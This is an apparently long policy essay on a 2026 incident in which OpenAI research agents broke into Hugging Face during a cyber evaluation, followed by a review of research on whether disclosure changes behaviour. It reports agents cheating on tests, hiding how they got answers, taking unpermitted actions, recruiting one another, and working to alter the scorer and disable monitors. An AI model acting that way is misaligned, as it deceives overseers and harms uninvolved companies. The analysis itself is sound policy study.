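| Agents leave a restricted environment | Mythos Preview, April | Partial, because a user had told it to |
| Agents hide how they got an answer | METR, May and June | Partial |
| Hundreds of separate agents cooperate | METR, June: one instance instructs another | Weak |
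| Agents attack an uninvolved company | METR, May: agents could act without permission inside AI companies | Weak |

Some results that seem to belong in this table came too late to be public warnings. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, but it published this on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI's later report on unsanctioned actions by agents covered tests it ran at the end of July. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), the head of the security firm Horizon3.ai says one of its prototypes got out of a home network in 2019, but he told Axios this in August 2026, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had ignored a public warning.

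The published findings gave OpenAI good reason to monitor every cyber evaluation closely, but they gave no one much reason to expect hundreds of agents to attack Hugging Face. The signals inside OpenAI resembled the attack much more closely, since they involved the same benchmark, the same kind of message board and the same unauthorised internet access. OpenAI's staff saw these signals but did not work out what they meant in time.

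### Which responses cite the breach?

Several companies and authorities acted over the following ten weeks, although some had other reasons as well.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Link to the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 to 25 July | OpenAI disables ExploitGym and shuts down the research model | Stated by OpenAI |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training of models intended for release | Stated by OpenAI, which also cites Astra's capabilities |
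| By 26 August | Alabama's attorney general sends OpenAI a subpoena | Part of an investigation into the breach |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training | Anthropic's own incidents are a closer cause |
| 5 to 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | The breach is its subject |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | One of several possible reasons |
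| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on AI safety | Mostly timing |

OpenAI's August pause is the best documented response. The company's summary of the incident lists training delays among its responses and describes the setback to its research as significant. OpenAI announced the pause eight days before the three August reports came out, so their publication can't have caused it, but the internal investigation behind them could have. OpenAI paused training again in September after a separate incident, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests of that model.

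The link between the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's pause is less direct. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier may have encouraged Anthropic to check or report its own tests. But Anthropic would have had reason to pause even without the Hugging Face breach, because its own models had done something similar.

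Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that attorneys general from states other than Alabama had asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents.

The public appeals to slow down are harder to attribute to the breach. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) mentions an industry open letter, which OpenAI helped organise in late August, in its account of how the breach shook the field. In a September essay, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of development. He was also worried that AI systems were starting to speed up the development of their successors, a concern he could have had without the breach. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him within days.

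The White House accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump had dismissed calls for guardrails only two weeks before he signed it. By the time he signed, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, which could explain his change of position and was both more recent than the breach and more directly relevant to the administration. The breach probably contributed to the concern that led companies to sign, but we can't separate its effect from that of the later incidents based on timing alone.

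The dates of two other cases can mislead. On 30 September, when the breach was still prominent in the news, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an investigation of the leading AI companies. But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. In California, legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in February 2025, 17 months before the breach. As introduced, SB 813 would have set up private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have created a register of AI auditors. The breach could have affected only later amendments to the bills and votes on them.

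### Why a victim moved people more than a score

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters including oil spills and earthquakes, defines the term more narrowly. In his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare, it causes harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. Such an event gives people who already want a policy change a chance to press for it.

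The breach fits most of this definition. Officials and the public learned within days of each other that a named company had been the victim. The harm was fairly limited, but the breach suggested that worse was possible. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident." The breach fits the definition least well on rarity, since several companies soon reported incidents of their own.

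A test score leaves room to doubt whether the danger exists outside the test. On 7 July, a few days before the attack, a co-founder of the security company Armadin said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. The breach provided direct evidence that agents could break into a company's production servers, so nobody had to infer this from a benchmark.

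When an incident has a real victim, there are also people whose job is to respond. Hugging Face could report a crime, and the attorney general could investigate an event that had already happened. Grok's images also had identifiable victims. METR's May report involved no injured party, and any officials who read it would first have had to decide whether it fell within their responsibilities.

The attack alarmed people because no human had directed it. The size of the harm doesn't seem to explain the reaction. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A much larger theft by ordinary criminals might have had less influence on AI policy.

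### How measurement shaped the story

The breach drew attention that tests had not, but people still needed measurements to understand it. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July OpenAI found stolen credentials in files its agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack on its systems. Without both companies' records, they might have taken much longer to realise they were investigating the same incident.

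Early reports mentioned two models that had cheated on a test. By late August, investigators had published counts showing that hundreds of agents had divided up the work, recruited one another and kept going for days. This called for different precautions, because a safeguard designed to watch one agent at a time can miss what a group is doing.

The apparent motive also changed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported, based on Hugging Face's analysis, that the agents were looking for answers to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that the agents appeared to be after the scorer instead. A company could mostly prevent the theft of answers by hiding them better. Agents that try to alter the record of their own work are a more general problem, because investigators rely on the same kinds of records.

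OpenAI also measured what might have prevented the breach. It replayed the incident through its current monitoring system, which would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In a new evaluation, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that surround its public product. OpenAI produced these results itself and improved the monitor with hindsight, so they may overstate how well it would catch an unfamiliar incident. The results explain the company's choice of remedies. It now requires monitoring of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

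Experts still disagreed despite the better records. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) quotes experts who blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers argue that stronger security will not be enough as agents improve. OpenAI's report supports both views. It describes missed alerts and monitors that nobody had switched on, but also agents that found flaws the software's maker did not know about. The security failures explain this breach fairly well, but the agents' persistence is a better reason to worry about future breaches.

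### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for a choice governments face when a technology changes quickly. They can act early and risk adopting rules that prove useless or harmful, or wait for strong evidence, which may come in the form of serious harm.

A simple calculation shows why the answer depends on the action. Let p be the chance of harm, L the loss it would cause, and C the cost of preventing it. Acting is worthwhile if

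p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping an evaluation for a day costs $100,000 and would prevent a breach that costs $10 million. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of that breach is above 1 percent. By this reasoning, OpenAI did not need strong evidence to stop the ExploitGym run on 27 June. Preventing the same $10 million loss could never justify a halt to AI development that cost $10 billion. Only much larger harms could justify that halt, and there is much less evidence for them.

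People who want early action argue that demands for evidence can be a way to delay it. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research on smoking, and a tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product." AI companies can do this even more easily because they hold most of the evidence. The public learned in August about signals that OpenAI's staff had seen in May. A government that wanted proof before requiring disclosure would not have had it, because only disclosure could provide that information.

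The counterargument is that weak evidence leads to bad rules, and the breach supports this too. In June, the most prominent published results concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release. If a legislature had responded by requiring tests before public release, the rule would not have covered the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The breach also happened during a safety test, so a rule that only required more cyber evaluations could have increased the risk. Some security practitioners also think companies exaggerate. Horizon3.ai's chief executive accused the leading labs of "fear-mongering" about a problem that his field had been managing for years.

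This argument is strong against detailed technical rules based on a few early results, but much weaker against rules that produce evidence. According to The Decoder, METR called on companies after the breach to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. A rule requiring this would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small, because the logs would show that. OpenAI invited its investigators voluntarily and chose what they could examine. A law could give investigators the power to examine the company's safeguards and its decision to let the June run continue.

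Anyone who waits for a clearer incident is also assuming that the next one will leave good records. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of earlier cases, lists 25 that combined overreach with deception. No agent in those cases effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence, but in July the agents were working on ways to do this. The investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the original transcripts, but they couldn't rule this out for the days after 13 July, when the agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

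## Studies of when published results change behaviour

OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments all acted in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, but other incidents in the same period make it hard to tell what caused each response. Researchers in other fields have been better placed to study cause and effect. Some compared thousands of businesses before and after a government began publishing results, and others randomly chose which officials to tell about a piece of research. They found that published results can change behaviour, though sometimes for the worse, but one of the most cited findings has since come into doubt.

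### Disclosure that fits everyday decisions

*What Makes Transparency Work* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009) compares eight American disclosure policies, including those on company accounts, nutrition labels and toxic pollution. It argues that a successful policy first changes what people buy, where they work or how they vote. The organisation that disclosed the information then notices and improves its conduct to win those people back. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) says the most important condition for success is that both the people who use the information and the organisations that disclose it make it part of their everyday decisions.

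Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Diners see the grade in the window when deciding where to eat, and a manager with a C can see that fewer customers are coming. By contrast, *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) describes the official information that American workers get about dangerous chemicals as so technical that it is largely incomprehensible.

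People can also use information for purposes other than the intended one. Policymakers introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005) point out in *From Food to Finance* that dieters who only counted calories often did little about saturated fat, which was the more serious risk. In another example from the brief, American banks must publish data on their mortgage lending by race and income, and regulators can consider those data when a bank asks to merge with another.

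### Restaurant grades and a disputed result

Inspectors in Los Angeles had scored restaurants for years without displaying the results to diners. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to introduce grade cards. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, using inspection records and confidential tax data. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. A restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5 percent more revenue than those with a B.

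Scores can also rise because inspectors become more generous. Fung, Graham and Weil's Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that this happened. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which generous scoring can't reduce. They compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive disorders in case hospitals were admitting fewer patients of every kind. On this evidence, the cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by about 20 percent.

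Many officials found that figure persuasive. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, report that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study came out in 2003. In 61 percent of the debates they identified, somebody cited the study's finding on illness to support grades.

Ho and colleagues discovered a problem with the finding while they were planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They extended the five years of hospital data to 26 and added records of reported illnesses. These showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California a few years before the grade cards, mainly because of contaminated eggs. Cases were already falling when the cards arrived, and they fell just as much in Orange County, which did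 not grade its restaurants:

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

A study of this kind subtracts the change in the comparison area from the change in the area with the new policy. For 1997 to 1998, that gives

(16.1 − 20.0) − (12.0 − 20.3) = +4.4

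Los Angeles did worse than its neighbour, so this comparison does not suggest that the cards prevented illness, but it covers only two counties in one year and is only an illustration. For a better test, Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis on the other counties of Southern California as if those counties had introduced the cards in 1998. They found almost the same apparent effect there.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) still find a clear decline compared with central and northern California, but not a significant one compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the cards may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, for example through restaurant chains, but this would not easily explain why cases fell faster in Orange County than in Los Angeles in 1998. The outbreak is the simpler explanation. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader note in an earlier version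 of their paper that better study designs have too little statistical power to detect even a substantial effect, so grades might still prevent some illness.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners respond to grades is unchanged. But there is now less reason to think that kitchens became cleaner, because the hospital data were the main evidence that the higher scores reflected better hygiene.

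A later project in San Francisco supports the finding about diners. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that putting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12 percent for restaurants with low scores, relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that had received a warning were less likely to get another, which suggests that some of them improved.

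### Report cards on heart surgery

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after coronary bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. A surgeon can lower this rate by operating better or by avoiding patients who are likely to die. Suppose a hospital operates on 80 ordinary patients, of whom 2 percent die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10 percent die. Its death rate is 3.6 percent. If it turns away the very sick patients, the rate falls to 2 percent, though no one has received better care. Statisticians can adjust for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient may notice risks that the adjustment leaves out.

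*Is More Information Better* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to compare the two states with the rest of the country. It looked at everyone who had a heart attack as well as those who had surgery, because hospitals can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack.

After the report cards came out, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients. Very sick patients more often got less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover, according to a University of Bristol summary. But NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes that a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, overall, the report cards raised spending and worsened patients' health, at least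 in the short run, and that the sickest patients suffered most.

Other researchers disagree. California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* describes a Duke University study that found no evidence of reduced access to bypass surgery in New York, and that results there had "improved markedly". Healthier patients could explain the better results, but the finding on access is evidence against this. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) adds that patients were choosing hospitals while hospitals were choosing patients, which makes the two effects hard to separate. This objection is weaker against the finding that surgeons across a whole state operated on healthier patients, because patients who switch hospitals within the state don't change the state's average.

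The evidence that some hospitals avoided the sickest patients is fairly good but not conclusive. AI companies could be similarly selective when they decide which models to submit for testing or which benchmark results to publish.

### Reactivity in law schools

The surgeons' apparent preference for healthier patients is an example of reactivity. The best-known account of reactivity is *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. They studied U.S. News & World Report's annual ranking of American law schools, and interviewed more than 200 deans, other staff and students for this paper and a later book.

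They describe two ways in which a ranking changes what it measures. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. For many years, surveys of academics, lawyers and judges about each school's reputation made up 40 percent of the score. Few respondents knew every school well, so last year's ranking could influence their answers. Good students and donors also preferred highly ranked schools, so small and perhaps meaningless differences between schools grew into real ones.

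The other is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into one number. A law school that trains lawyers for poor rural areas and one that trains academics are hard to compare until somebody puts both on the same scale. Staff then pay more attention to whatever counts towards the score and less to everything else.

In response to the ranking, some law schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high admissions test scores. Others put students with low scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count at the time. Some gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs so the school could report them as employed. The scholarships changed which students a school attracted, but the temporary jobs mainly raised its reported employment rate.

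Interviews can show how people respond to a ranking, but not how large the effect is. Deans may also blame the ranking for unpopular decisions they would have made anyway. Still, the deans had good reason to feel trapped, because applicants and donors read the ranking whether or not a school approved of it. When Yale and Harvard stopped cooperating in 2022, the magazine kept ranking them using public data.

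### Governments and the Doing Business ranking

Rankings can also influence governments. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports compared how easy it was to start a company, get a building permit or enforce a contract in nearly every country. *The Power of Ranking* (Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, 2019) found that governments responded to the public ranking by choosing reforms that would improve their position. In a survey experiment, professional investors' views of a country's prospects depended partly on its rank. A finance minister who expects investors to notice a low rank therefore has a reason to act, which is the second stage in the account by Fung and colleagues.

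The researchers could not choose which countries the World Bank ranked, and it ranked almost all of them, so they had no good comparison group. Some governments might have made the same reforms without the ranking. The researchers' case study of India provides more direct evidence. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government publicly aimed for the top 50 and had several ministries work towards it.

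India rose from 142nd in the 2015 report to 63rd in the 2020 report, but businesses across the country may not have seen a comparable improvement. The index covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms elsewhere would not have affected India's rank. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development argued in 2018 that changes in the World Bank's method, not reforms, explained most of India's rise up to that point.

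The ranking's influence also gave governments a motive to pressure its producers. The World Bank suspended the reports in August 2020 because of data irregularities and ended them in September 2021 after an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The investigators reported that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 report under pressure from the Bank's leaders. A corrected ranking would have put China 85th instead of 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive when the report was prepared, disputed the findings about her role. CAISI's staff report informally to a White House office, and critics of that arrangement fear similar pressure.

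### Experiments with mayors and cities

Rankings put pressure on governments, but officials may also act because they learn something useful. *How Research Affects Policy* (Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini, 2021) tested this in experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after learning them. The officials valued large studies more than small ones.

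In the other, researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about studies of a simple policy, sending reminder letters to taxpayers. This raised the chance that a municipality adopted the letters by 10 percentage points. Because the mayors were chosen at random, the information almost certainly caused the difference. The effect is modest, but it is the strongest evidence in these studies that research can lead to a decision.

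In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to the way they communicated with residents, such as rewording a letter. Although the cities knew the results and had tested the changes on their own residents, they adopted the new version in only 27 percent of cases. The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted.

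Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the message. Cities adopted 67 percent of changes to existing messages but only 12 percent of entirely new messages. The researchers think the main reason is organisational inertia. Once somebody puts better wording into a monthly bill, it goes out every month, but a new postcard needs a budget and a person who remembers to send it again.

The cities were not randomly assigned to use old or new messages, so the two kinds of trial might have differed in other ways. But the gap is large, and it suggests that officials can read, understand and believe a result without acting on it.

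Reminder letters are also among the easiest policies to adopt, because they are cheap, a mayor can order them, and no powerful industry opposes them. Evidence in favour of delaying an AI model would face much more resistance, so these rates probably overstate the effect that AI safety results would have.

### Advice and a simulation for AI

The evidence about AI is much weaker. The think tank RAND offers practical advice based on experience, not experiments. Wei, presenting slides by his colleague Ella Guest, recommends choosing what to test by asking whether a demonstration of that capability would get policymakers to act. The capability chosen may not be the most worrying one, but it should connect to something officials already care about and to a tool they already have, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention. RAND also tests many models on many benchmarks, because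 officials want an overview of the field more than a comparison of two or three systems.

This advice is consistent with what DellaVigna and his colleagues found, since an official can use a result in an existing export-control process more easily than in a law that has not been written yet. The drawback is that new kinds of danger may have no such process. Testers who chose only subjects that officials already worried about might not have looked, for example, for agents that cooperate to deceive a scorer.

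Dave and colleagues study a wider set of actors in their simulation. It contains six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers, and it runs for 40 monthly rounds. Each company has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. Each benchmark gives these abilities different weights:

score = (weight 1 × ability 1) + … + (weight 6 × ability 6) + random error

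Companies never see the exact weights, so they guess them from their scores. They divide their budgets between research, safety and product improvements. Customers choose a company partly by its scores, but their satisfaction depends on the abilities they need. The researchers measured the gap between a company's score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matched most closely.

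The evaluator then switched from public benchmarks to private ones with somewhat different weights. The gap shrank on ten of 13 benchmarks and widened on three when language models made the decisions for the companies, regulator and funders, and it shrank on nine when simple rules made them.

An invented example shows how a private test can overstate a model's ability more than a public one does. Suppose a public medical benchmark weights knowledge at 65 percent and reasoning at 35 percent, and a company's model scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning. Its overall score is 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.605. If the private version weights the two equally, the score rises to 0.65. The model is no better at medicine, so if the public score was already too high, the private score is further off. Something like this happened to the simulated benchmark for clinical reasoning.

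Secrecy by itself had no consistent effect. When the private benchmarks kept the public weights, the gap on a given benchmark widened in some runs and shrank in others. The result came from changing the weights, so the simulation is weak evidence that hiding test questions makes scores more accurate. Dave and colleagues use the weights as a rough stand-in for several problems, including leaked questions and training on similar tasks.

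The simulation can't show how real regulators behave, because its designers decided what the regulator could see and do. A language model plays the regulator, receiving public scores, incidents and news and responding with increasingly severe measures, separated by waiting periods. In one run, the leading company lost 36 percentage points of market share because of a critical incident, and the regulator ordered an audit five rounds later. That delay resulted from the simulation's rules and the model's choices, and the researchers could not check those choices against a real agency's. Real regulators also have to deal with courts, ministers and lobbyists. The main experiment changed the benchmarks and measured the gap, so it wasn't designed to test what makes a regulator act. Dave and colleagues suggest using the simulation to study disclosure laws and audits, but they have not yet done so.

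### Conditions for an effect

The studies support six conditions under which a published result is more likely to do some good:

| Condition | Main support | Does it carry over to AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People see the result when they are making a choice | Restaurant revenue in Los Angeles, and *Digitizing Disclosure* | Partly, because customers can compare products but often don't bear the harm |
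| The organisation notices how people respond | Weil and colleagues | Doubtful, because customers leave AI companies for many reasons |
| Raising the score requires real improvement | Dranove and colleagues, and Espeland and Sauder | Yes, but it is harder to achieve because companies can train models on similar tasks |
| The people who produce the score can resist pressure | The end of *Doing Business* | Yes, and many testers depend on companies for access |
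| The reader can act cheaply | Hjort and his co-authors | For software fixes, but not for halting a model |
| The action fits an existing routine | DellaVigna, Kim and Linos | Probably, for example in reviews before a model's release |

The evidence for these conditions varies in strength. Only the Brazilian experiment assigned information at random, and it tested a cheap policy without comparing it with an expensive one. The evidence for the condition about pressure comes from a single scandal.

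The conditions that depend on customers are the least likely to carry over to AI. Diners have a selfish reason to heed a C grade, because they may get sick if they ignore it. Many AI safety benchmarks, however, measure harms to people who never chose the product. A business that buys a model capable of helping someone build a weapon is unlikely to be the victim, and the same ability may make the model more useful to it. "Gender Shades" differed in that the companies' customers had a reason to want fewer mistakes.

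Fung and colleagues also warn that disclosure is suitable only when it is acceptable for some people to remain at risk. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it and letting drivers choose, because leaded petrol can seriously harm children's brains wherever drivers keep buying it. Similarly, if AI models could help cause thousands of deaths, a ranking that led eight out of nine companies to add safeguards would still leave everyone exposed to the ninth company's model.
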